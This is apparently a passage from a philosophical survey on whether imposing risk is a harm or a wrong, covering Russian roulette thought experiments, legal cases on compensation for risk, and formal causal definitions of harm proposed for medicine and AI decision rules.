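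The account fits Roulette less well. Shooter had as much power over Target, her sleeping housemate, the night before, so the power alone doesn't explain why playing was wrong. The fact that she used it explains more, but she would also use it if she drew a moustache on Target's face, and the bullet clearly matters to why playing was wrong.

It is also unclear whether this is a view about wronging without harming. If freedom is part of a good life, dominating people makes them worse off, much as losing options does on Oberdiek's account. A defender could reply that the fault lies in the relation between the two people. *Imposing Risks: A Morally Risky Affair* takes this approach, arguing that putting someone at higher risk can create a defective relation, either domination or exploitation, in which one person takes unfair advantage of another's vulnerability.

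### Because she could have killed her

Most people would say Shooter's game was wrong because she could have killed Target. They probably wouldn't mention legitimate expectations or republican freedom. Maheshwari uses this point in her 2024 paper against what she calls Isolationism, which explains the wrong of a risk by something other than the wrongness of what is risked. She puts Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Kumar in this group, along with Placani's dignity account and her own work with Nyholm. She thinks such explanations leave out the most natural one, though she doesn't think they are mistaken.

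On her alternative view, Unificationism, it is wrong to risk killing someone because killing is wrong. One reason to accept this view is that risking an act is more wrong when the act itself is more wrong. If Shooter's gun could at worst have bruised Target, playing the game would have been much less wrong, because bruising people is less wrong than killing them.

Tom Parr and Adam Slavny had already proposed an account of this kind. They hold that risking an act is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that would make the act wrong. Maheshwari objects that some of those facts don't become more probable. If Shooter had meant to kill Target, her intention would help explain why the killing was wrong. But she had that intention before she pulled the trigger, so pulling it didn't make the intention any more likely. Maheshwari also suspects that the account is close to the claim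 that risking a killing is wrong because it risks a killing.

On Maheshwari's own Simple Account, when it is wrong to risk doing something, the general moral fact that doing it is wrong explains why. Thomson had pointed out that if the gun doesn't fire, there is no harm to explain why anyone's rights were infringed. Maheshwari replies that Thomson was looking for a particular fact, such as the wrongness of Shooter's killing Target, which doesn't exist because Target is alive. The general fact that killing is wrong exists whether or not the gun fired. It also explains why it is wrong to fire a gun that the shooter doesn't know is fake, even though a fake gun, like Beth's blank, creates no objective risk.

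However, the account doesn't tell us when a risk is wrong. A careful driver setting off for work also risks killing someone, and killing is just as wrong in his case. Maheshwari recognises that the size of the risk matters. We may give a starving man food that carries a slight risk of poisoning him, but not food that will probably do so. She therefore also needs something like McCarthy's sliding scale. Her account explains why a risk of death is serious, and his scale helps us decide how large a risk is acceptable.

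### Paying for a risk that did no harm

If Shooter wronged Target, Shooter may also owe Target compensation. On standard theories, a person is liable to someone only if she caused them harm, and usually only if she was at fault. McCarthy, in *Liability and risk*, criticises all of these conditions and makes imposing a risk central to liability. On his view, infringing someone's right normally creates a duty to compensate them, and imposing a risk on someone infringes their right whether or not an injury follows.

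This sounds absurd at first, because drivers don't send money to everyone they pass. McCarthy answers that there are two ways to compensate someone for a risk. Under the Direct Payment Rule, a person who imposes a one-in-ten risk of a $100 loss pays $10. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, he pays $100 if the loss occurs and nothing if it doesn't. A guarantee that he will do so is full compensation for the risk, because the other person ends up no worse off either way:

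0.1 × (−$100 + $100) + 0.9 × $0 = $0

A driver who must pay for any injury he causes has already compensated the people he endangers but doesn't injure. Requiring payment only for injuries also costs much less to administer than requiring payment for every risk. With risks of one in 10,000, paying for every risk would require about 10,000 times as many payments, and somebody would have to calculate the size of each risk.

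But Shooter was risking Target's life, and a guarantee is no use to someone who has died. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss McCarthy's example of a hospital experiment that accidentally exposes a visitor to radiation, slightly raising her chance of an incurable cancer. They suggest immediately paying her whatever she would have accepted beforehand to run the risk. She would keep the money even if she never fell ill. By the same reasoning, Shooter might owe Target a payment at breakfast.

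They also defend the theory against the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who argues that it can't explain why liability depends on carelessness or why damages match the victim's loss. They answer the second point with the Natural Lottery Rule. On the first, they propose counting only the extra risk that carelessness adds to the risk there would be if everyone took care. They admit that this is something of a legal fiction, but its advantage is that careful drivers would no longer infringe anyone's rights. Another objection, based on Perry's work, is that the law should compensate only harms and a risk isn't one. They reply that liability requires only a wrong.

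Their theory also allows rules that don't depend on luck. Suppose ten drivers each impose on each of the other nine a 5 per cent risk of a $200 injury. Under what they call the Hybrid Rule, each driver is liable for nine contributions of $10, which go to whoever gets hurt. A driver who hits somebody therefore owes no more than an equally dangerous driver who doesn't. Handfield and Pisciotta offer the theory as a standard for reforming negligence law, but concede that an account based on causing harm probably describes the existing law better.

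McCarthy denies that we have a right against harm separate from our right against risk. If we had both, an injured pedestrian could apparently claim compensation twice. In his view, knowingly harming someone is imposing a risk with a probability of one. It follows that a speeding driver who puts two pedestrians at the same risk, killing one and narrowly missing the other, has infringed their rights equally seriously, a conclusion many people will find hard to accept.

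## Whether the harm of risk can be added to the harm of the outcome

Philosophers who think that risk is itself a harm can't rule out double compensation the way McCarthy does, because nobody doubts that the injury is a harm too. They need to say how much harm a driver does to a pedestrian if he endangers her and then hits her.

Bowen thinks that people who count risk as a harm have no good answer to whether it adds to the harm of the outcome. In his example, Threatener exposes two people to a risk of the same electric shock, with a probability of 0.5 for Victim 1 and 0.25 for Victim 2. If risk harms people at all, a larger risk presumably harms them more, so if both escape the shock, Victim 1 has still been harmed more than Victim 2. Now suppose both get the shock. They have the same burns, but Victim 1 has also borne the greater risk, so Victim 1 must have been harmed more in total. Most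 people would say that the two have been harmed equally. Bowen calls this the Magnitude of Harm Problem.

For illustration, he scores the shock at 100 and the risk harm at 100 times the probability of the shock. Victim 1's total is then 100 + 50 = 150 and Victim 2's is 100 + 25 = 125. If compensation is proportional to harm, Threatener owes Victim 1 a fifth more, though a doctor could find no difference between the victims. The scoring also implies that a lesser injury can leave someone as badly off as a worse one. Someone who suffers an injury scored at 100 after facing a 20 per cent risk of it has a total of 100 + 20 = 120, and someone who suffers an injury scored at 80 after facing a 50 per cent risk of it has a total of 80 + 40 = 120.

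Bowen allows that Threatener may *wrong* Victim 1 more, which could confuse our judgment about harm, so he replaces Threatener with lightning. If lightning strikes two people, it is very hard to believe that the strike was worse for the one it was more likely to hit. Neither seems to have suffered more harm all things considered, which counts against the objection that we call their harms equal only because we are thinking of the burns.

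The strength of this intuition depends partly on the numbers. If the risk harms were 1 and 0.5, the totals would be 101 and 100.5, and nobody's intuitions are precise enough to distinguish them. But Bowen can fairly use the intuition against Finkelstein and Placani, who, he points out, share it.

### Absorbing the risk into the injury

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd argues that calling a risk a wrong is circular, because a risk is always a risk *of* some wrong. Placani replies by distinguishing the harm of the risky act, which she compares to a seed, from the injury that may grow out of it. That removes the circularity, but someone who breaks a leg now seems to have suffered two harms that could be added together. The harms may even be endless in number, since if somebody pushes a person's sledge down an icy hill, the risk of a broken leg may rise continuously until the crash, and each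 increase could count as another harm. Placani thinks a broken leg is the same harm however it came about.

Her solution, which Finkelstein shares, is that the injury, if it occurs, absorbs the harm of the risk, as a grown plant includes its seed, so we count only the injury. We count the harm of the risk only if the injury never occurs. Victims 1 and 2 then each have a total harm of 100 if they get the shock. If they don't, the total is 50 for Victim 1 and 25 for Victim 2.

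Bowen objects that this makes the shocks unequally harmful. The shock adds 50 to Victim 1's harm, raising it from 50 to 100, but adds 75 to Victim 2's, raising it from 25 to 100. It is hard to see how identical burns could do less harm to the person who was more likely to get them. At a probability of 0.99, the risk has already harmed the victim by 99, and the shock adds only 1.

The figures would make sense for share prices. Suppose a share will be worth 100 if a company survives and nothing if it fails, and investors price it at its expected value. When the probability of failure rises from zero to 0.5, the price falls to 50, so the failure itself costs shareholders only another 50. Had the probability risen only to 0.25, the price would have fallen to 75, and the failure would have cost 75. But the share price returns to 100 if the company survives, whereas on the absorption view Victim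 1 never gets her 50 back. Zhou's account is closer to the share price, because it holds that Shooter's spin made Target worse off for only a few seconds.

Bowen also asks why the risk harm should persist only if the injury doesn't occur. One possible answer is that if the shock occurs, its probability must have been 1 all along, so both victims bore the same risk. That answer also implies that the probability was zero for anyone who escapes, so they suffer no risk harm.

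One more defence of absorption uses the earlier case of Ann and Anna. Ann harms Beth by shooting her, even though Anna would have shot her otherwise, so an event can apparently do more harm than the difference it makes. Perhaps the shock does 100 of harm to each victim and pre-empts risk harms that would otherwise have done them 50 and 25 of harm. The differences of 50 and 75 would then not measure how much harm the shock does.

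With Ann and Anna, we can see how the pre-emption works: Ann kills Beth before Anna can. A shock can't prevent a risk that the victim has already borne. Bowen says that a defender would have to explain why the risk harm stops counting, and he considers two explanations:

- On the desire account, Victim 1 wants to avoid the risk only because she wants to avoid the shock, so this desire stops mattering once she gets the shock. But Bowen thinks frustrating a desire of that kind was never bad in itself. If she wants safety for its own sake, as Bloggs does, it isn't clear why the shock should cancel her loss.
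- On the dignity account, the victim suffers a single insult, which is part of the injury if one occurs. But a greater risk is presumably a greater insult, and it is just as great whether or not the shock follows. So Victim 1 has the same burns and a greater insult, and the totals differ again.

The second reply is a weaker objection to Placani than it may seem. A lightning strike involves no contempt, so her account correctly implies that two people struck by lightning have suffered equally. The total harm differs on her account only when somebody has treated one victim with more contempt than the other, and it is less obvious that the totals should be equal in that case.

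### What a planner would do

A safety regulator or an engineer has to choose before anyone knows who will get the shock, so she needs the expected total harm for each option. Let *p* be the probability of the harmful outcome and *h* the size of its harm. If only outcomes count as harms, the expected total is *ph*.

If the risk harm is also *ph* and she adds it in full, the victim suffers it whatever happens:

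*ph* + *ph* = 2*ph*

With absorption, the victim suffers *h* if the shock occurs and *ph* if it doesn't:

*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *ph* = *ph*(2 − *p*)

| | Victim 1 (*p* = 0.5): shock | Victim 1: no shock | Victim 1: expected total | Victim 2 (*p* = 0.25): shock | Victim 2: no shock | Victim 2: expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only outcomes harm | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Risk harm added in full | 150 | 50 | 100 | 125 | 25 | 50 |
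| Risk harm absorbed | 100 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 43.75 |

Suppose insulation that would remove the risk to Victim 1 costs the equivalent of 60. A planner who counts only outcomes won't buy it, because it prevents an expected harm of 50, but one who also counts risk harm will, with or without absorption.

If the planner adds the risk harm in full, she doubles every expected harm. She still ranks dangerous options in the same order, but she gives up more of other things for safety. That change disappears if she agrees with Finkelstein that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, because she then has to double the benefits too.

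Harms that are certain to happen are more awkward for her. If a certainty counts as a risk with a probability of 1, a certain shock scores 200, twice the harm of the shock itself. If it doesn't count as a risk, a certain shock scores 100 and a 60 per cent risk of one scores 120, so she would rather give somebody the shock for certain than expose him to a 60 per cent risk of it.

Absorption avoids this, because *ph*(2 − *p*) equals *h* when *p* is 1. But it nearly doubles the score of small risks and hardly raises that of large ones, so it penalises spreading a danger over many people. A certain shock to one person scores 100, while a 1 per cent risk to each of 100 people scores 199, although both cause one shock on average. Exposing 51 people to a 1 per cent risk each causes about half a shock on average but scores 101.49, so the planner would choose the certain shock instead, which few people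 who care about victims would do.

We can also write the absorption formula as *h* × [1 − (1 − *p*)²]. The bracketed term is the probability of suffering the harm at least once in two independent exposures. A planner who uses absorption therefore treats one round of Russian roulette as seriously as a planner who counts only outcomes would treat two rounds, with a fresh spin before the second. If we score Target's death at 600, the total for one round is 100 when we count only outcomes and about 183 when we use absorption.

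### When the extra weight is double counting

Absorption adds *ph*(1 − *p*) to the expected outcome harm. This is the risk harm to someone who escapes, *ph*, multiplied by the probability of escaping, 1 − *p*. Whether adding it is double counting depends on what people who escape have lost.

If Victim 1's risk scores 50 only because a shock scores 100 and has an even chance of happening, the planner has already counted that 50 as expected outcome harm. Adding it again would be like subtracting both the fall in the company's share price and the expected cost of the company's failure.

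If the danger keeps Victim 1 awake for a week, she has suffered a separate loss, and the planner should count it. The size of that loss depends on how badly she slept, not on *p* times *h*. If she is shocked at the end of the week, the lost sleep still counts in addition to the burns, because the burns don't undo it. The planner's total should therefore be *ph* + *s*, where *s* is the expected separate loss. Philosophers who think that a pure risk takes away options, security or dignity are claiming that *s* can be above zero even when the victim notices nothing. If they are right, the planner should include that loss too, but will need some way to measure it other than multiplying the injury by its probability.

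A planner can easily count even a real loss twice. In *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, Scheuerman (2012) imagines that Craig is selling his house to Sharon for $100,000 when an inspector finds that its pipe valves are a type with a 0.1 per cent failure rate. Sharon lowers her offer to $80,000, and Craig accepts. Scheuerman agrees that Craig was harmed, but says the harm is the lower price, not the risk of a leak. Sharon, however, has gained a $20,000 discount for taking on that risk. A planner who adds Craig's loss to the expected cost of a leak but forgets Sharon's discount counts the risk from the valves twice.

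### Paying for risks that never materialise

Scheuerman examines American lawsuits over dangerous products that haven't hurt the plaintiff. For example, Judy Khan's artificial heart valve worked well, but she learned that valves of its type fractured at a rate of 11 per 1,000. A California court rejected her claims for negligence and breach of warranty because her valve had not failed, though it let her sue for fraud.

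Scheuerman argues that the law should not compensate people for such risks. She uses Feinberg's account of harm and follows Stephen Perry in calling risk harm a fiction that makes up for our ignorance of causes. She also argues that the law should not compensate for risk even if it were a harm, partly because of a calculation by Judge Frank Easterbrook in a 2002 case about defective tyres. In his example, a firm sells 1,000 widgets for $10,000 each. Ten of them fail, each causing a $50,000 loss, and the injured buyers recover $500,000. The other 990 buyers say they would have paid only $9,500 if they had known of the risk, so they claim $500 each, or $495,000 in all. The firm pays $995,000 for a defect that caused a loss of $500,000.

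This is the absorption formula applied to 1,000 buyers:

1,000 × 0.01 × $50,000 × (2 − 0.01) = $995,000

The injured buyers get nothing extra for having been at risk, and the uninjured ones get the full value of the risk.

A buyer who paid the price of a sound widget but can recover $50,000 if hers fails has in effect also received insurance worth $500, so the $500 is not a separate loss. She has overpaid only if the law would not in fact compensate her, for instance because the firm has gone bankrupt.

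To avoid paying twice, the firm could instead pay only for the risk, as under McCarthy's Direct Payment Rule. Scheuerman objects that this overpays everyone who escapes the injury and badly underpays anyone who suffers it. She also thinks paying for both the risk and the injury would make manufacturers spend too much on safety. Her argument depends on liability for injuries already making them careful enough, and the evidence for that is weak. Scheuerman cites a study by Jonathan Cardi and two colleagues in which the threat of liability had no statistically significant effect on participants' willingness to take risks.

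Her conclusion covers only what she calls private risks, which have local effects and which individuals can partly control, such as the risks from defective cars. She would leave these to government agencies, which can order a recall before anyone gets hurt.

### Barker and TransUnion

The House of Lords' decision in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006) seems to take the opposite view of risk. It concerned mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. When several employers have wrongfully exposed a worker to asbestos, it may be impossible to prove whose fibres caused the disease. In *Fairchild* (2002), the Lords had let such workers sue anyway. According to the law firm CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims*, any one of the employers could then be liable for the full amount. In *Barker*, the Lords held by four to one that each employer should pay only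 its share. According to a digest from BIICL, a legal research institute, the majority treated the creation of the risk as the damage, so an employer's share depended on how much of the risk it had created.

Lord Hoffmann's reasoning treated the risk as the harm, but only if the worker had actually developed mesothelioma, as Kramer (2006) pointed out in *Barker v Corus*, a post to a mailing list for lawyers. An employer whose workers all stay healthy owes nothing under the rule. Absorption has the reverse condition, since it counts the risk separately only if the disease doesn't occur.

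Total damages under the rule also never exceed the damages for the disease itself. Suppose three employers created 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the risk, and damages for the disease are £200,000. They pay £100,000, £60,000 and £40,000, which add up to £200,000. In effect, the Lords used risk to divide the harm of one outcome among the people who might have caused it.

Parliament soon intervened, as Lord Phillips recalled in a later UK Supreme Court judgment. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 again made each responsible employer liable for all the damage in mesothelioma cases. This matters most when one employer has gone out of business without insurance, because the remaining employers have to cover its share, which the worker would have lost under *Barker*.

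*TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, is closer to a case of pure risk. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had put misleading alerts in the files of 8,185 people, saying that their names potentially matched names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The alerts on the other 6,332 stayed in its files, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence that these people knew about them.

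The Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 could claim damages over the alerts. Federal courts can hear a claim only from someone with a concrete injury. The Court accepted that a risk of future harm can entitle a person to an order that stops the danger, but said it does not entitle her to damages unless the harm occurs or the risk itself causes some separate harm. Justice Kavanaugh compared the 6,332 to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, with no crash to sue over. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that the violation of a person's own legal right is enough for a lawsuit, even if it does no further harm.

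### Liability without any harm

Thomas's position is compatible with the view that Shooter wronged Target without harming her. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Ronen Perry (2022) propose to rebuild the law of negligence on a similar basis. They begin with Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter whose railway employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He showed no signs of illness but sued for his fear of cancer and the cost of medical check-ups. The US Supreme Court rejected both claims in 1997, although he could have recovered damages if he had developed cancer.

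Adar and Perry would let someone in Buckley's position sue as soon as the employer creates a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. They argue that the present law contradicts itself. An employer owes each worker a duty of reasonable care and breaches that duty by acting carelessly, before any disease appears. Yet if none appears, the law treats the worker as though nobody had wronged him. They also think it wasteful to wait for people to fall ill when a court could act earlier. Their possible remedies include injunctions, nominal damages, punitive damages and payments based on the size of the risk.

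Easterbrook's calculation is a problem for payments of that last kind if injured people can also claim in full. It doesn't affect an injunction, because a court can order an employer to remove the asbestos without putting a price on the risk or deciding whether the risk has already harmed anyone.

Adar and Perry largely agree with Scheuerman about harm, although they reach the opposite conclusion about liability. They call the idea that a risk can by itself make someone worse off "highly dubious" and, like Handfield and Pisciotta, base liability on the wrong. A court could therefore adopt their whole proposal without accepting that risk is a harm. It could also accept that risk is a harm and still refuse to award compensation for it, because millions of small claims would cost too much or because the money might run out before the injured could collect it.

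The legal decisions also involve other questions. *TransUnion* depended on which disputes the US Constitution allows federal judges to hear, a limit that doesn't bind state courts. When Parliament changed the rule in *Barker*, it decided who should bear the loss if an employer can't pay. A statute about that can't change how bad risk is for the people who face it.

Many American courts do award compensation for a lost chance to patients like the boy in *Hotson*. Adar and Perry describe two explanations that lawyers give for these awards. One is that the lost chance is a new kind of harm, and the other is that the only harm is the patient's injury and the court has relaxed the usual rule about proving who caused it. The patient gets the same sum on either explanation, so the award itself doesn't show why the court made it.

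## How formal definitions and AI safety rules classify a risky action

Unlike a court, a programmer who wants an AI system to avoid harm needs a definition the system can calculate with. Computer scientists and statisticians have proposed several since 2022. Most of their examples are medical, but we can also apply the definitions to Roulette, where they don't all give the same answer.

### Roulette as a causal model

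Many of these definitions use a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for calculating each one from its causes. Roulette needs only three variables: whether Shooter plays, where the cylinder stops, and whether Target dies. Target dies if Shooter plays and the bullet stops under the hammer. The model includes no cause for where the cylinder stops, so the modeller treats that as noise and gives each of the six positions a probability of one sixth.

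We can also use the model to work out what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Suppose Shooter plays and Target dies. We keep the bullet where it was, change Shooter's choice from playing to staying in bed, and solve the equations again. This time Target lives, so Target's death depended on Shooter's choice. We can't learn this directly from statistics about past games, because nobody observes the same night with both choices.

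### Harm measured from a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual account of harm into a formula. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action. In medicine, the default might be a placebo or whatever the clinical guidelines recommend. In Roulette, it is staying in bed. If an action *a* led to an outcome *y*, and the default would have led to *y*′, the harm is

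max{0, *U*(default, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *y*)}

where *U* is the utility of the person on the receiving end. If the action left her better off, the formula gives zero and not a negative harm. If we aren't sure what the default would have led to, we average over the possibilities, using what we know about what did happen.

If survival has a utility of 0 and death a utility of −600, then the harm is 600 if the gun fires. If the chamber is empty, Target survives and would have survived anyway, so the harm is 0 − 0 = 0. Before Shooter pulls the trigger, the expected harm is 100, or one sixth of a death. On the outcome view, this 100 is a forecast of outcome harm, and it falls to 0 once we know that the chamber was empty.

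But the utility in this formula can depend on the action as well as the outcome, so a defender of risk harm can use the formula too. Suppose Target wants, for its own sake, that nobody play roulette with her, and we count the frustration of this desire as a loss of 20. Surviving a round then has a utility of −20, so the formula gives a harm of 20 when the chamber is empty. If dying in the game has a utility of −620, the expected harm rises to 120. (If we leave it at −600, treating the loss as already included in the death, the expected harm is about 117.) The formula doesn't determine whether to enter the 20 at all, which is Bowen's question about the currency of harm. A designer who enters it also has to avoid double counting. And because she assigns the 20 to playing rather than to a probability, she needs another figure for a game with two bullets.

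Richens and colleagues also prove that the expected utility of an action, minus that of the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. A system that maximises expected utility therefore treats any amount of harm as offset by an equal amount of benefit. They propose subtracting a penalty of λ times the harm, so that each unit of harm counts 1 + λ times as much as a unit of benefit. In a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, setting λ to 100 lowers the best daily dose from 19.3 mg to 17.3 mg. In the same model, a doctor could cut the expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the improvement in symptoms.

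### Harm measured from a default level of wellbeing

Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, there is no harm under the formula, because the doctor did what the default required. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. They replace the default action with a default utility, a level of wellbeing below which an outcome can count as harmful. On their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

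They leave the default open to argument, and regard this as an advantage. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect one, but not in countries where nobody expects a tip.

Their definition also handles the case in which Ann shoots Beth, but Anna would have done it if Ann hadn't. It uses Halpern's account of causation, which lets us hold some actual facts fixed while changing others. Anna did not in fact shoot Beth. If we hold that fixed and suppose Ann didn't shoot either, Beth lives. So Ann caused the death and harmed Beth.

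How a formal definition classifies an action can depend on which alternatives the modeller includes. In one example, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Because it is designed to allow its driver, Bob, ten seconds to react, it steers into a safety fence without alerting him. This injures him, but less severely than a collision would have. On the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the car harmed Bob, but it did not do what they call strict harm, because the only alternative in the manufacturer's model was the collision. Bob says he could have swerved around the other vehicle if alerted. If we add that option to the model and believe him, the car strictly harmed him.

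In Roulette, this definition agrees with the formula that uses a default action. If the chamber is empty, Target wakes up in her usual health, so she isn't below any plausible default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure harm by how far her actual utility falls below the default or below what the better alternative would have given her, whichever is lower. This again gives 0 for an empty chamber, 600 for a death and 100 in expectation. They assign utilities only to outcomes, so a defender of risk harm would have to treat "alive after a round of roulette" as a different outcome from "alive" and give it a utility below the default.

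A default utility can also make a system very cautious. In one of their examples, a drug keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery cures her, with a utility of 1, but kills her with probability *p*. If the default is full health, the drug causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of *p*, so surgery is less harmful when *p* is below one half. If the patient has grown used to the drug and the default is 0.5, the drug causes no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.5*p*. A system that only minimises harm will then reject the surgery even if *p* is one in a million, because it ignores any gain above the default. Such a system also needs to measure benefit.

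### The same odds with different numbers of victims

In Roulette, we can work out the expected harm from the risk profile, because we know that Target would have lived if Shooter had stayed in bed. Usually we don't know what would have happened to each person otherwise. Suppose half the patients with a disease recover without treatment, and 80 per cent recover with it. Some of those who die after treatment might have recovered without it. Here are three ways to divide 100 patients that fit these figures.

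| | Fewest made worse off | In between | Most made worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Recover only if treated | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Recover only if untreated | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 | 0 |

In every column, 50 patients recover untreated and 80 recover treated, so we can't determine from these rates alone which column is right, however large the trial. The treatment may make nobody worse off, or it may kill 20 people who would have lived without it.

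Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that these limits are the tightest that such figures allow. The share of people harmed must be at least as large as any fall in the recovery rate. Here the rate rises, so the lower limit is zero. The share harmed can't exceed the share who recover untreated (50 per cent) or the share who die treated (20 per cent), so the upper limit is 20 per cent. More information about the patients can narrow the range. But the two limits coincide only if, for each group of people who are alike in every respect we have measured, one of the options has a certain outcome. Roulette meets this condition because Target is certain to survive if nobody plays.

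Richens and colleagues introduce their own theory with two drugs for a disease that half of patients survive untreated. The gentle drug cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The harsh drug cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Eighty per cent survive on either drug, so a patient's risk of death is the same. Under their definition, with no treatment as the default, the gentle drug harms nobody, while the harsh drug harms 10 per cent of patients, because half of the 20 per cent it kills would have recovered without it. They say that doctors systematically favour the gentle drug for this reason.

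Beckers and colleagues agree that the gentle drug is less harmful, but put the figures at 16 per cent for it and 20 per cent for the harsh drug. They take being cured as the default and compare each drug with every alternative. On the gentle drug, 20 per cent of patients die. If the two drugs work independently, the harsh drug would have saved 80 per cent of those patients, which gives 16 per cent. The harsh drug kills 20 per cent, and all of these deaths count, including those of patients whom the disease would have killed later. Beckers and colleagues object to taking non-treatment as the default because a hospital that treats nobody would then harm nobody, and so look better than one that uses the harsh drug.

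That is a fair objection to minimising harm alone, as Richens and colleagues define harm, but the system they propose also counts benefit. If survival scores 1 and death scores 0, the harsh drug is worth 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment is worth 0.5, so the system would leave patients untreated only if λ were above 3.

### Harm as worse odds

Some statisticians doubt that doctors should use these counterfactual figures. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast counterfactual harm with what they call interventionist harm. A treatment does interventionist harm to a patient if her expected utility is lower with it than without it, given the relevant facts we know about her. Calculating this requires only the risk profile of each option, which a trial can supply. Sarvet and Stensrud note that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in a standard textbook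 of medical ethics, include not imposing risks of harm among a doctor's duties.

In Roulette, Target's expected utility is −100 if Shooter plays and 0 if she doesn't, so playing is an interventionist harm whichever chamber comes up. The definition therefore counts a pure risk as a harm. Because it uses an evidence-relative probability, Rowe's interference objection applies to it. It also implies, oddly, that a drug with excellent odds does no interventionist harm to a patient it happens to kill. This makes sense as a judgment of the doctor's choice, but it is hard to accept as an account of what happened to the patient.

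Sarvet and Stensrud say they don't promote either approach, but most of their criticisms concern the counterfactual one. They point out that if policymakers give extra weight to counterfactual harm, more people will generally die. Suppose, for the 100 patients in the table, that a health service counts each person the treatment kills as three times as important as each person it saves. If the first column is right, the treatment saves 30 and kills nobody, so the service approves it. If the last column is right, the treatment saves 50 and kills 20. Since 3 × 20 is more than 50, the service rejects it, and 50 of the 100 patients die instead of 20.

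Many people hold some version of the view that a death the doctor causes is worse than one the doctor fails to prevent, and that avoiding 20 of the first kind is worth the downside. But the health service can't find out which column is right, and patients normally couldn't learn which group they were in. Sarvet and Stensrud think this is a serious problem for a public policy, because nobody can check from the results whether it achieved its aim.

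The disagreement disappears if both kinds of death have equal weight, because the number saved minus the number killed is 30 in every column. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl defend the counterfactual approach. In a later reply to them, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue that people using either approach will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

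Another difficulty arises when there are more than two options. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible results from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Result for patients | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | One sixth die (1); five sixths still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
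| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); half recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Five sixths develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); one sixth recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who changes treatment whenever the new one helps at least as many people as it harms will therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of the patients would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics.

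This is a good reason not to choose treatments by counting who gains and who loses, because the count ignores how much each person gains or loses. It is a weaker objection to Richens and colleagues, who measure the size of each harm. If they keep the same default action throughout, each option gets a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. It could still become circular if they changed the default every time the doctor adopted a new treatment.

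### A revolver with seven chambers

In *Russian roulette* (2024), Gelman and Mikhaeil found a problem for counterfactual harm in a different version of the game. A person must play with one of two revolvers, each holding a single bullet. One has six chambers and the other has seven, so the seven-chamber gun is obviously the better choice.

Now suppose the six-chamber gun is the default and the two spins are independent. The probability that the other gun would kill the player when the default would have spared him is 1/7 × 5/6 = 5/42. The probability that it would save him when the default would have killed him is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. If harm counts one and a half times as much as benefit, the weighted harm of switching is 7.5/42 and the benefit is 6/42. Under this weighting, the player should keep the gun that is more likely to kill him, which is absurd.

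*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends such unequal weights in other settings. Suppose, using the same numbers, that 6/7 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if a judge set cash bail, and 5/6 would if the judge released them. Many people would think the judge could still reasonably release them. It matters that bail is something the judge does to people, whereas neither revolver is the default.

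One solution in *Russian roulette* is to compare the player's chances of survival instead of the outcomes. The seven-chamber gun gives him 6/7 and the six-chamber gun 5/6, so switching does him no harm. This is a sensible way to choose a gun, but as a repair to the theory of outcome harm, it turns a pure risk into a harm when we apply it to Target. Shooter's game reduced her chance of survival from 1 to 5/6. If harm is a loss of chance, she suffered one sixth of a death, or 100 on our scale, even though the chamber was empty.

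Even if the world is indeterministic, imposing a risk need not itself be a harm. A standard structural causal model assumes that, once we fix the noise, there is a fact about what each action would have led to. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) drops the assumption of universal determinism and generalises the models to allow for chance. But Adam survived his minute in front of the radioactive atom and would certainly have survived without it, so comparing the two outcomes still shows no harm. We get a harm only if we replace his actual survival with his earlier chance of survival, and the mathematics doesn't require this.

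### Three rules for choosing in advance

A system that has to act before the outcome is settled can avoid some of this dispute. It needs a rule for ranking risk profiles, and the rule can treat a risk as a reason for caution without treating it as a harm. But different rules can lead to very different choices. Suppose an AI system running a warehouse can have a crate moved in three ways. If a worker carries it, he will certainly get blisters, a harm of 1. If he uses a trolley, he has a 10 per cent chance of breaking a toe, a harm of 10. If he uses a crane, he has a 1 per cent chance of having his hand crushed, a harm of 60.

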